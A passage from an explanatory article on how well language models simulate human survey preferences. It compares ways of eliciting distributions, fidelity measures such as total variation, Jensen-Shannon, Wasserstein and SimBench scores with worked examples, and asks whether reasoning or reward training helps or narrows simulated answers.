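# How well language models simulate human preferences, and whether reasoning models do it better

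## What it means for a language model to simulate human preferences

Simulating human preferences with a language model means having the model answer a survey question, or make a choice, as a described person or group would. A language model is a program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given passage. People write a great deal about what they buy, believe, fear and vote for, so a model trained to continue their writing also learns a good deal about who tends to prefer what. Researchers, pollsters and companies would like to extract and use that information because asking a model is cheaper than asking people.

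Silicon sampling is the use of a language model's answers in place of those from a sample of human respondents. Fidelity, often called "algorithmic fidelity" in the literature, is how closely the simulated answers match those of the people they stand for. Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps them greatly with mathematics and programming. It is much less clear whether this helps them simulate preferences, because a preference, such as a person's taste in books, is not the solution to a problem.

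### One question from start to finish

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, how Americans voted in the 2016 presidential election. Much later work follows the same steps.

The researchers took respondents from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and wrote a persona for each one. A persona is the description that the model answers from. In this study, it was a short first-person backstory that gave facts such as the respondent's race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance, and led up to an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers measured the probability that GPT-3 would continue the sentence with each candidate's name, then averaged these probabilities across all the backstories. The average for Donald Trump was 0.432, compared with his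 share of 0.477 among the human respondents.

An error of 4.5 points in one candidate's share is small for a program that nobody had built to predict votes, but it is large for a pollster, because in a two-candidate race it makes the margin wrong by nine points. The test was also easy, since GPT-3 learned from text that people wrote both before and after the election.

The personas need not copy real individuals. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used only the make-up of the group, such as the proportions of women, Republicans and churchgoers. They built 5,441 personas by drawing each trait separately at random, then had the later model GPT-3.5 name a candidate for the 2020 election once per persona. Over ten runs, Joe Biden's share ranged from 56.6% to 58.0%, compared with 58.9% among the ANES respondents. Personas that copied the actual respondents matched less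 closely, at 55.6%.

Drawing each persona's traits separately ignores how those traits are correlated, so it produces more liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats than any real electorate contains. Yet it moved the total closer to the truth, which is odd if the personas are meant to represent real people. The errors about different kinds of people probably cancelled out. A good match on the total is therefore rather weak evidence that the model got any particular kind of person right.

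### Getting a distribution out of the model

A survey result is a distribution, the share of people who chose each option. Researchers commonly use three methods to get one from a model, and these methods can give very different results.

Argyle and colleagues used token probabilities. A token is a word or piece of a word, and before producing each one the model assigns a probability to every candidate. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave the model survey questions with lettered options and took its log probability $\ell_i$ for each letter. They converted these into shares with $p_i = e^{\ell_i} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, excluding the option to refuse, which they treated separately. One call to the model yields the whole distribution. If a model reasons before answering, the letter probabilities depend on the particular steps it has just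 written, so a researcher would have to let it reason many times and average the probabilities.

The second way is to sample answers by asking the model the question many times and counting how often it picks each option. Sun and colleagues sampled one answer per persona. Others sample repeatedly from the same persona.

To get a stated distribution, the researcher asks the model once what percentage of the group would choose each option, rather than sampling its answers repeatedly.

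Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a coin to show that the measured distribution depends heavily on how it is elicited. They told models that a coin lands heads with some probability *p* and asked for a flip. Since the prompt contains *p*, the token probability for heads should equal it, but it was often far off. The results were much closer to *p* when the models stated the distribution or wrote out thirty flips in a single reply.

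Survey questions and book ratings showed the same pattern. Meister and colleagues scored the models by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, so that 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. GPT-4 scored 0.229 with stated distributions, 0.278 with thirty answers in one reply and 0.550 with token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the people surveyed, scored 0.363, so whether GPT-4 did better than this baseline depended on how it was asked. Much of the error in the token probabilities came from their being too concentrated, and a correction that flattens them lowered GPT-4's score to 0.273. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures will have changed since, but a poor match measured from token probabilities alone may reflect the method as much as the model.

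Prompts also differ in whether they ask the model to simulate a person or a group. A single-person prompt asks it to answer as one described individual, such as a divorced 52-year-old woman with a high school diploma who votes Republican. A population prompt asks it to answer for a whole group at once; Meister and colleagues asked for an answer "from a group of Democrats". Human answers vary between people of different kinds and among people who fit the same description. With single-person prompts, the personas supply the first kind of variation, but the second requires the model to answer differently when it receives the same description again. If it gives every 52-year-old Republican the same typical answer, the simulated group will look more uniform than the real one. When a population prompt asks the model to state how the group's answers are distributed, that distribution has to include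 both kinds of variation.

### Group shares, individual answers and the model's own leanings

Predicting what share of a group prefers each option is different from predicting each person's answer, and a method can do well on one by doing badly on the other. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer option A, 40 prefer B, and nothing in their descriptions tells them apart. A model that answers A every time is right about 60 people but overestimates A's share as 100%. A model that answers A for 60 people chosen at random and B for the other 40 gets the shares exactly right but is right about only 52 people on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

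Argyle and colleagues aimed to simulate groups, and wrote that fidelity in their sense does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual. Researchers who simulate individuals usually give the model far more than a line of demographics. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions each, which researchers can use to build a "digital twin" of each person. On held-out questions, the twins matched the person's answers 72% of the time on average. This is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answer when asked again, which implies that people repeated their answers roughly 82% of the time.

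A researcher can also ask the model the question without giving it a persona. The answer then reflects the model's defaults, which few researchers would call opinions. This is not simulation, although people confuse the two. A model may lean liberal by default and still answer well as a conservative, or the reverse. Santurkar and colleagues measured both. They first asked models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys without describing a person, then repeated 500 contentious ones, telling the models which group to answer for. The description usually brought the answers somewhat closer to the group's, but models that had matched some groups better than others continued to do so. Defaults therefore affect simulations, and a researcher who wants to know how well a model simulates people has to test it with a persona.

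### Base models, post-training and three things called reasoning

How a model responds to a persona depends a good deal on its training. Developers first train it only to predict text, which produces a base model such as the original GPT-3. A base model continues the text it is given, so a question about voting works well when phrased as an unfinished sentence. All later training is called post-training. Developers typically train the model on examples of instructions with good replies, then adjust it according to human ratings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant. Post-training changes which opinions the model's answers favor and how much the answers vary, as well as their style.

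A reasoning model has gone through an additional kind of post-training, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its steps while attempting many problems, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the steps that led to good results more likely. The written steps are called the chain of thought, and the reasoning budget is the limit on how much of this text the model may generate before answering.

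Studies of simulated preferences use the word "reasoning" for three different comparisons. In the oldest, researchers prompt a single model and, in some runs, ask it to write out its steps before it answers. Any change comes from the instruction and the text that follows it, so the comparison can show whether writing first alters the match with human answers, but not what training a model to reason would do. A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after a rating cannot have shaped that rating. A study that asks for answers with reasons has therefore not necessarily tested reasoning.

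Changing the reasoning budget is a cleaner experiment for models that have such a setting. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, ran their commercial models at the lowest setting by default, then raised it in a side test and found that some of the models came closer to covering the range of human respondents. Because only the budget changes, this is good evidence about the effect of extra reasoning in a model already trained for it. It can't show whether that training helped or hurt, because a reasoning model at its lowest setting has still had the training and can't stand in for a model that never did.

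The remaining comparison is between a reasoning model and a different model that answers directly. It is the easiest to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret because the two models usually also differ in size, data, release date and the rest of their post-training. It may still be enough for a buyer choosing between two products. Showing that reasoning caused the difference requires a matched pair, meaning two models that started from the same base model and differ, as nearly as possible, only in the training to reason.

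*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) compares "fast" and "slow" simulation, which differ in how many answers the model gives per call. Slow sampling asks the model a few questions at a time, while fast sampling collects answers to a whole questionnaire in one reply. The terms do not refer to whether the model reasons before answering.

### From GPT-3 to commercial panels

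Most of the later debate was already present in the early results. Argyle and colleagues made the optimistic case that a model given the right backstory reproduces the patterns of particular groups, not just one average voice. Santurkar and colleagues then compared nine models with 60 US demographic groups. Without a persona, every model was further from the general public's views than any of the 60 groups was. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's models trained further on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people. One of these, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It put over 99% on approval of Biden, whereas Democrats mostly approve of a Democratic president, but not that uniformly.

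Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) asked whether simulated survey answers would be useful to political scientists. They gave ChatGPT the profiles of 7,530 ANES respondents, generated thirty simulated respondents from each, and had them rate parties and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, though that is a loose test. The simulated ratings varied too little, especially for racial and religious groups. The links between respondents' traits and their ratings were even less accurate. When the researchers ran the same regressions on simulated and human data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly, and nearly a third of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave different results in July 2023 than it had in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

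In at least one survey, a far stronger model than the ChatGPT of 2023 showed the same pattern. Lam and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate thirty respondents for each of 2,012 people in Singapore, and again found moderately good averages with too little variation.

Simulation is appealing because it is cheap. In the same study, simulating 60,360 respondents cost about $600 with the slow method and $300 with the fast one. Human respondents are expensive and increasingly hard to find. Only 0.5–2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the comparison.) Researchers use simulations to test questionnaires before giving them to people and to guess at the views of groups that are hard to recruit. Commercial use has gone further.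 The simulation company Aaru has reached a valuation of $1 billion, and the survey firms Qualtrics and Ipsos are developing panels of simulated respondents, according to *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the statistician Nate Silver's website. The news site Axios reported, based on Aaru's findings, that most people trust their doctors and nurses, but didn't tell readers that the "people" were language models.

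How much an error matters depends on how the simulation is used. A simulated questionnaire pilot that misses a confusing question wastes a little money. Planning an experiment from simulated data is riskier, because the responses vary too little, which makes effects look easier to detect than they are. In one example from Bisbee and colleagues, the ChatGPT data implied that 33 respondents would be enough to detect a rise in partisan hostility, while the human data implied that nearly ten times as many were needed. In published polling, the views of people the model gets wrong are left out, and some groups are affected more than others. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that simulated surveys were poor at estimating public opinion in general and especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

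## How fidelity is measured

Suppose 60% of the people who answered a survey question chose the first option, 30% the second and 10% the third, and a model simulating them gave 45%, 35% and 20%. The model ranked the options correctly, but it underestimated the first option's share by 15 percentage points and doubled the third's. Whether this counts as a close match depends on the measure, and studies of simulated preferences use many. All the examples below use the human distribution $p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10)$ and the model's distribution $q = (0.45, 0.35, 0.20)$, with $K = 3$ options.

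### Distances between distributions

In symbols, the total variation distance that Meister and colleagues used is:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = \frac{0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10}{2} = 0.15$$

*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) explains this distance as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match, here 15 in 100. That makes it the easiest of the distances to interpret. Its weakness is that it counts every misplaced percentage point equally. Raising a 1% answer to 11% adds as much to the distance as raising a 50% answer to 60%, and a misplaced answer counts the same whether it went to a neighboring option or to the far end of the scale.

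Jensen-Shannon divergence comes from information theory. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/m_i)$, which grows as $m$ becomes a worse prediction of $p$. Used directly on a simulation, the Kullback-Leibler divergence has an awkward property: it is infinite if the model gives no answers at all to an option that even one person chose, and models whose answers vary too little do this often. The Jensen-Shannon version avoids the problem by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, $m = (p+q)/2$:

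$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q\,\|\,m)$$

In the example, $m$ is (0.525, 0.325, 0.15). With logarithms to base 2, the two terms are 0.0224 and 0.0204 before halving, so the divergence is 0.021 bits. The Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root, 0.146.

Those two numbers describe the same mismatch, and a reader who confuses them will be off by a factor of seven. The base of the logarithm also changes the value. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports the divergence with natural logarithms in some tables, the divergence with base 2 in another, and the distance in still others. The example comes out at 0.015 on the first scale (maximum 0.69), 0.021 on the second (maximum 1) and 0.122 on the third (maximum 0.83). The paper labels each one, but a figure copied without its label would be hard to interpret.

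The divergence also shrinks faster than the errors do, so small mismatches produce very small divergences. If each of the model's three errors were half as large, total variation would halve to 0.075, while the divergence would fall to roughly a quarter of its original value.

Neither of these measures takes account of the order of the options. That is right for brands of noodles and wrong for a scale that runs from "agree" through "neutral" to "disagree". Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, counts how much probability must move and how far. For options in order it is the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares:

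$$W(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| \sum_{i \le k} p_i - \sum_{i \le k} q_i \right|$$

The cumulative shares are 0.60 and 0.90 for humans and 0.45 and 0.80 for the model. The gaps of 0.15 and 0.10 add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.25 scale steps. Moving people between options to match the model gives the same result. Out of every 100 people, five move one step, from the first option to the second, and ten move two steps, from the first to the third, which makes 25 steps per 100 people. If all 15 had moved only one step, total variation would still be 0.15, but Wasserstein distance would fall to 0.15.

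The distance can be larger on a longer scale, so many studies divide it by $K - 1$, which gives 0.125 here. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the distance in answer-option steps. Both versions assume that all steps are equally large, although the step from "neutral" to "disagree" may mean more to people than the step from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) combines normalized Wasserstein distance and Jensen-Shannon distance with equal weight. The combined score partly reflects the order of the answer options, but it doesn't show which kind of error produced it.

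### Significance tests, first choices and rankings

A chi-squared test asks a different question, namely whether the people surveyed could plausibly have come from a population with the model's shares. It compares the human counts $O_i$ with the counts $E_i$ that the model's shares imply for a sample of the same size:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

With 100 people, the human counts are 60, 30 and 10, and the model implies 45, 35 and 20. The three terms are 5, 0.71 and 5, for a total of 10.71. With two degrees of freedom, a value that large would occur by chance about once in 200 samples (p ≈ 0.005), so the test rejects the match. With 40 people and the same percentages, the total is 4.29 and p is about 0.12, so the test does not reject the match.

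A significance test combines the size of the model's error with the size of the survey, so the same error can be significant in a large survey and not in a small one. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the model matches people. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's choices between visual designs with people's choices in 78 tasks and found a significant difference in 44% of them. The 2,073 participants were spread over 29 studies, an average of 71 each, so some of the remaining tasks may have shown no significant difference only because there was too little data. In a survey of 10,000 people, errors too small to matter become significant. The test also treats the model's shares as exact, which ignores the noise in them when they come from sampled answers.

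First-choice agreement measures only whether the most popular option is the same in both distributions, as it is in the example. This may be all that matters to a design team that will build one of three layouts, but it doesn't measure the margin, and when the top options are nearly tied, a difference of one or two people can reverse the result. A small distance between the distributions also doesn't guarantee first-choice agreement. In the tasks that Kuric and colleagues studied, the average Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.17, not much more than the example's 0.146, but the model identified people's favorite only 53% of the time.

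Rank agreement compares the whole order of the options. Kuric and colleagues count the proportion of options that hold the same position in both rankings, which is 1 in the example. This count penalizes small errors heavily. If a model ranking four options swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth, it scores 0. Spearman's rank correlation gives the same pair of swaps 0.6. It is calculated as $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (K(K^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the number of places by which option $i$ moved. Both measures ignore the share of answers each option received. A model that put 98% of its answers on the first option, 1.5% on the second and 0.5% on the third would agree perfectly with the human ranking.

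### Correlation across conditions, and spread

Many studies vary something, such as a price or the wording of a message, and want to know whether the model's answers move as people's do. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between the human average $x_c$ and the model average $y_c$ across conditions $c$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_c (x_c - \bar{x})(y_c - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_c (x_c - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_c (y_c - \bar{y})^2}}$$

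Correlation measures only whether the model's results follow the same pattern as the human results. Suppose the question in the example is asked at three prices, and the share of people choosing the first option falls from 0.60 to 0.50 to 0.40, while the model's share falls from 0.45 to 0.44 to 0.43. The correlation is 1, even though the model's response to price is a tenth of the human response.

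Simulated effects can also be too large even when they correlate closely with the real ones. Park and colleagues simulated the participants in five published experiments and found a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects, but the simulated effects were, at the median, 4.9 times too large. That might be good enough for a researcher who wants to know which intervention works best, though five experiments are few to base a correlation on. Inflated effects, like low variance, mislead researchers who are planning the size of an experiment.

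Because the correlation is calculated from averages, it also doesn't measure disagreement between people. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an artificial predictor that always gives the exact human average for each condition. Its correlation is 1, even though its answers have no spread within a condition. Some of the models tested in the paper predicted a purchase under every condition, which leaves their correlation undefined because the formula divides by zero.

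Normalized entropy measures spread directly:

$$H(p) = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the options have equal shares. The humans in the example score 0.82 and the model 0.95, so the model makes opinion look more evenly divided than it is. This is the reverse of variance collapse, in which simulated answers vary less than human ones. Entropy alone does not measure fidelity, because it doesn't depend on which option got which share. A model that answered (0.10, 0.30, 0.60), the human distribution in reverse order, would match the human entropy exactly.

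All of these measures treat each question separately, so they cannot show whether people who give a certain answer to one question also tend to give a certain answer to another. Showing that requires measuring the correlation between answers.

### The SimBench score

A distance of 0.15 is hard to judge without a baseline. If people split almost evenly on a question, guessing equal shares for every answer would do better, but if nearly everyone agrees, getting within 0.15 might require real knowledge of their views. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, therefore compares the model with the equal-shares guess.

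The derivation is short. Let $u$ be the distribution that gives every option the same share, here one third each. Its total variation distance from the human answers is (0.267 + 0.033 + 0.233)/2, or 0.267. The model's distance is 0.15, so it has removed 0.117 of the 0.267 that a person with no knowledge would get wrong. Expressed as a percentage, that is the score:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(p,q)}{\mathrm{TV}(p,u)}\right) = 100\left(1 - \frac{0.15}{0.267}\right) \approx 44$$

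A perfect prediction scores 100, predicting equal shares for all options scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. No single lower limit applies to all questions. If the model had predicted that everyone would choose the first option, its distance would have been 0.40 and its score −50.

The formula is undefined when people are evenly split, because the denominator is zero, and when they are almost evenly split it can give extreme scores for small errors. If the human shares were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, equal shares would be off by only 0.007, and a model that was off by 0.05 would score about −650. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the denominator with its average over all the test cases in the same dataset. Averaged over the benchmark's general-population questions, the denominator is 0.335, and with that figure the model in the example would score 85.

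After this repair, the score on a single question also depends on the dataset it belongs to. The example would now get 55 rather than 44, but the same prediction on the same question would get 25 in a dataset where the average was 0.20. Predicting equal shares still scores 0 on average over a dataset, but it scores above 0 on questions where people are divided and below 0 where they agree. The score is therefore best read as an average over many questions. The best of the 45 models in the paper reached an average of 40.80.

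Hu and colleagues also checked how much their results depended on using total variation as the measure. Across a subset of the models, total variation had a correlation of 0.92 with Jensen-Shannon divergence and −0.57 with rank correlation. The second figure is negative because a good match means a low distance and a high rank correlation. Using the other distance would therefore change that comparison little, but using rank correlation would change it considerably.

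### What to compare a score with

Hu and colleagues chose equal shares as the baseline because it is the easiest to beat. Any other baseline would include some knowledge of the answers, so a score of zero would no longer mean zero skill. But a model can score well above zero by knowing only what people generally choose.

The pooled baseline is a harder test for studies that vary a condition. It combines the human answers from all conditions and predicts that same distribution for each one. Moon and colleagues, who call it the marginal baseline, used it in a study of noodle purchases under 12 promotions, where no model predicted the number of packs people would buy more accurately than the baseline did. The baseline matches the overall distribution of answers but does not account for the effect of any promotion. A model that does worse may still respond to the promotions in the right direction,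 but its other errors outweigh that advantage. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since the baseline uses human answers that a researcher simulating a new survey would not have.

When a study scores both individual answers and the correlations between them, an ordinary statistical model can serve as the baseline. *Plausible but Not Valid*, a 2026 audit of simulated respondents, uses a Gaussian copula, which imitates the distribution of human answers to each question and the correlations between answers. If a language model doesn't beat the copula on those features, the audit treats it as adding nothing to the human statistics.

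Baselines set the bottom of the scale. The top is usually not a perfect score, because the human figures are themselves estimates. If 100 people answer a question, their shares differ a little from those of the population they came from, and even a model that knew the population's shares exactly would appear to be wrong. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give a formula for how wrong. Each observed share varies around the true one with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/n}$, the average size of a normal error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, and total variation adds up half the errors:

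$$E[\mathrm{TV}] \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\,\sum_i \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

For the shares in the example, this noise floor is about 0.05 with 100 people and 0.08 with 40. A measured distance of 0.15 is three times the floor with 100 people but less than twice the floor with 40.

Ignoring the floor can produce false findings, such as apparent support for the common belief that models fail on people who defy stereotypes. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos scored simulations of groups defined by two or more traits, the largest errors were for unusual combinations such as Republican atheists and Black Republicans. Surveys contain few such people, so their human figures are the noisiest, and the penalty for unusual combinations disappeared once the researchers subtracted the expected noise. The same problem affects SimBench, which allows groups as small as ten people in two of its datasets.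 With ten people and the shares in the example, a perfect simulator would be off by about 0.15 on average, as much as the imperfect model in the example.

A researcher can also measure the noise without a formula by splitting the human sample into two random halves and finding the distance between them. This shows how much people disagree on the same task, which can change how a model's distance from them should be read. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), a group of models labeling text was at a total variation distance of 0.49 from the human labelers. Although that would be a very poor result for most survey questions, the human labelers, split into two groups, were 0.45 apart, and a randomized baseline scored 0.75.

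However, the distance between halves is too easy a target. Each half has only half the people, and both halves are noisy, so the expected distance between them is twice the noise floor for the full sample. With the 40 people in the example, two halves would typically differ by 0.16. The model, with a distance of 0.15, would seem to match people as well as they match each other, even though a perfect simulator would have a distance of 0.08.

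Correlations have the same kind of ceiling. If two halves of a sample correlate at $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full sample as $2r/(1+r)$. The square root of that is the highest correlation a noise-free prediction could be expected to reach. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), the ceiling for averages compared across societies was 0.90. Squaring this gives 0.81, so about a fifth of the variation between societies in the survey was sampling noise, which no model should reproduce.

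*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows how much the ceiling can vary within one survey. Rankings of the questions by mean answer correlated at 0.98 between two halves of the human sample. Rankings based on ideology correlated at only 0.35, which puts the ceiling for the full sample at about 0.72. On the ideology ranking, one model correlated with a half-sample at 0.47, better than the other half of the humans did. A model can do this without superhuman insight because its predictions don't have the sampling noise that the other half-sample has.

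The highest score a simulation can realistically reach is even harder to see when the score is a composite. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives simulations a score from 0 to 1 that combines several properties, with 263 people as the reference. When some of those people were held out and scored as if they were a simulation, they reached about 0.83.

### People who change their own answers

For simulations of individuals, the natural reference is how often people repeat their own answers. Park and colleagues asked 1,052 adults questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, and repeated the questions two weeks later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 35% of the time, and always choosing the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time.

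Results are often reported as a model's accuracy divided by the retest rate, which can make the model look better than it is. A model given only each person's demographics was right 60.4% of the time, or 76% of the retest rate. Always choosing the most common answer, which uses no information about the person, reaches 75% of the retest rate. The model therefore closed only about a twentieth of the gap between that baseline and the retest rate. The digital twins that matched people at 88% of their retest rate need the same comparison to show how much of their accuracy came from information about the individuals.

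The retest rate is not a strict limit either, because a model could in principle exceed it without any error in the study. Suppose people are slightly undecided and choose option A with a probability of 0.8 each time they are asked. They agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but always predicting A is right 80% of the time. A retest two weeks later also counts genuine changes of mind as inconsistency. The amount by which a model falls short of the retest rate is therefore not an exact measure of how much a better model could gain.

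### When the measure decides the verdict

In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026), two measures give opposite impressions of the same data. The study used a published survey of 20 practitioners from security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks, about how they handle alarms. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, each simulated the answers of a group of 20 such experts ten times.

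The researchers first compared the distributions by Jensen-Shannon divergence, reported as 1 − JSD so that higher is better. By this measure the models were close to the experts and to one another. Then they used the chi-squared divergence, reported as $1/(1+\chi^2)$, and most of the models did badly. Here $\chi^2$ is a distance and not the significance test, so the number of respondents does not enter the formula. With the human shares as the reference it is

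$$\chi^2(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

The two results differ because chi-squared divides by $p_i$. As Giarimpampa and colleagues explain, the models got the general shape right but too often picked options that few experts chose, and chi-squared gives heavy weight to relative errors on rare options.

The worked example shows how strong this effect is. The model originally scores 0.98 by 1 − JSD (in bits) and 0.87 by the chi-squared score. If the human shares were instead 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, and the model made the same errors, its shares would be 0.54, 0.35 and 0.11. Total variation would still be 0.15, and 1 − JSD would fall only to 0.96. The chi-squared score would fall to 0.49, almost entirely because the model gave ten extra percentage points to an option that one person in 100 chose.

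Neither measure reliably shows how well the models simulated the security experts. A high value of 1 − JSD is easy to get. In the original example, a guess of equal shares would score 0.92. Chi-squared depends most on the options that few practitioners choose, and a sample of 20 gives little information about those because each person accounts for five percentage points. If 5% of all practitioners would choose some answer, there is a 36% chance that nobody in the sample does, and then the formula divides by zero. The study does show that chance variation in the models' output didn't cause their differences from the experts, because each model produced nearly the same distributions in all ten runs.

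The choice of measure can change which of two bad predictions scores worse. The table compares the scores of the model from the original example with those of two predictions that need no language model: one gives every option an equal share, and the other puts everybody on the most popular option.

| Measure | Model | Equal shares | Everyone on the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
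| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.021 | 0.076 | 0.236 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.146 | 0.276 | 0.486 |
| Wasserstein distance (scale steps) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Normalized entropy (humans: 0.82) | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds the first choice | Yes | No, all tied | Yes |
| SimBench score, this question only | 44 | 0 | −50 |

Giving every option an equal share is clearly a better crude guess than putting everyone on one option when measured by total variation or Jensen-Shannon. The two guesses tie on Wasserstein distance and chi-squared divergence, and putting everyone on one option scores better on first choice. The choice of measure therefore matters when comparing models that reason with models that answer directly, because a change that makes a model give the same answer more often can raise its first-choice agreement while moving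 its answers further from the human distribution.

The same disagreement appears in real data. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared models' answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey. For LLaMA 3, two of the paper's measures of mismatch correlated at only 0.276, so conclusions about where that model does well could depend heavily on which measure a study reported.

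## Why reasoning might help or harm a simulation

When a model reasons before it answers, it predicts the answer from its chain of thought as well as from the question. The chain of thought may include facts about the simulated people that the model would overlook if it answered immediately. But it may also lead the model to the most defensible answer, which many people wouldn't give.

### What a chain of thought could add

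Language models are trained on a great deal of text about most groups of people, but an immediate answer may draw on little of it. A model simulating Iowa farmers' views on a tariff can first write down what they grow, who buys it and how they usually vote, and those facts then affect its answer. Hu and colleagues found indirect evidence that knowledge matters. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Eight models is a small sample, though, and the correlation doesn't show that a model has to write facts down to use them.

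Reasoning before answering could also help a model apply a persona. A persona's facts may suggest different answers, as with a union member who attends an evangelical church, and a chain of thought lets the model consider them one at a time. But the model may apply the persona too consistently. If 75% of Republicans oppose a policy, a model that infers opposition every time a persona is Republican will produce 100% opposition among them and exaggerate the gap between the parties.

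The benefit should be clearest with population prompts, because combining subgroups takes arithmetic. Suppose 45% of a group is over 50 and 70% of those people support a proposal, while 40% of the younger people do. Overall support is 0.45 × 0.70 + 0.55 × 0.40, or 53.5%. A model that writes out these steps is more likely to get the total right than one that must answer at once, as long as its subgroup figures are good.

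### Deliberation that people skip

People often answer a survey question, or pick a packet of noodles, from habit or a general feeling. A model that first compares the price per gram may choose a different packet from the one most shoppers take. Hu and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought imposes an "overly rational deliberation" on answers that people reach by rules of thumb. This is their hypothesis for why reasoning didn't help in their benchmark, and they didn't test it separately. The problem should be worst in gambles and games, where the best choice can be calculated but many people never calculate it.

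Another objection, about how developers train models after pretraining, would apply even to a model that wrote nothing before its answer.

### The mathematics of narrowing

Suppose that in the training text, 60% of the people who face some choice pick A and 40% pick B. Pretraining adjusts the model's probabilities $q$ to reduce the average loss

$$L(q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

where $p$ is the distribution in the text. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.67 if the model gives A and B their true shares. It rises to 1.85 if the model gives them 99% and 1%, and it is infinite if the model gives B no probability at all. Because of this penalty, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model has to keep some probability on everything that occurs in its data. The best possible prediction is exactly 60/40. A base model should therefore preserve disagreement,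 although the disagreement it learns is among people who write, who may differ from the people a pollster would reach.

Reward training instead aims to raise the average reward $r(y)$ of the model's replies $y$. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the average reward equals the share of A, so the best policy is to answer A every time. That policy is still best if B earns 0.99. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because variety does not in itself raise the average reward.

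Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the original distribution and $\pi$ the new one, training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \; - \; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

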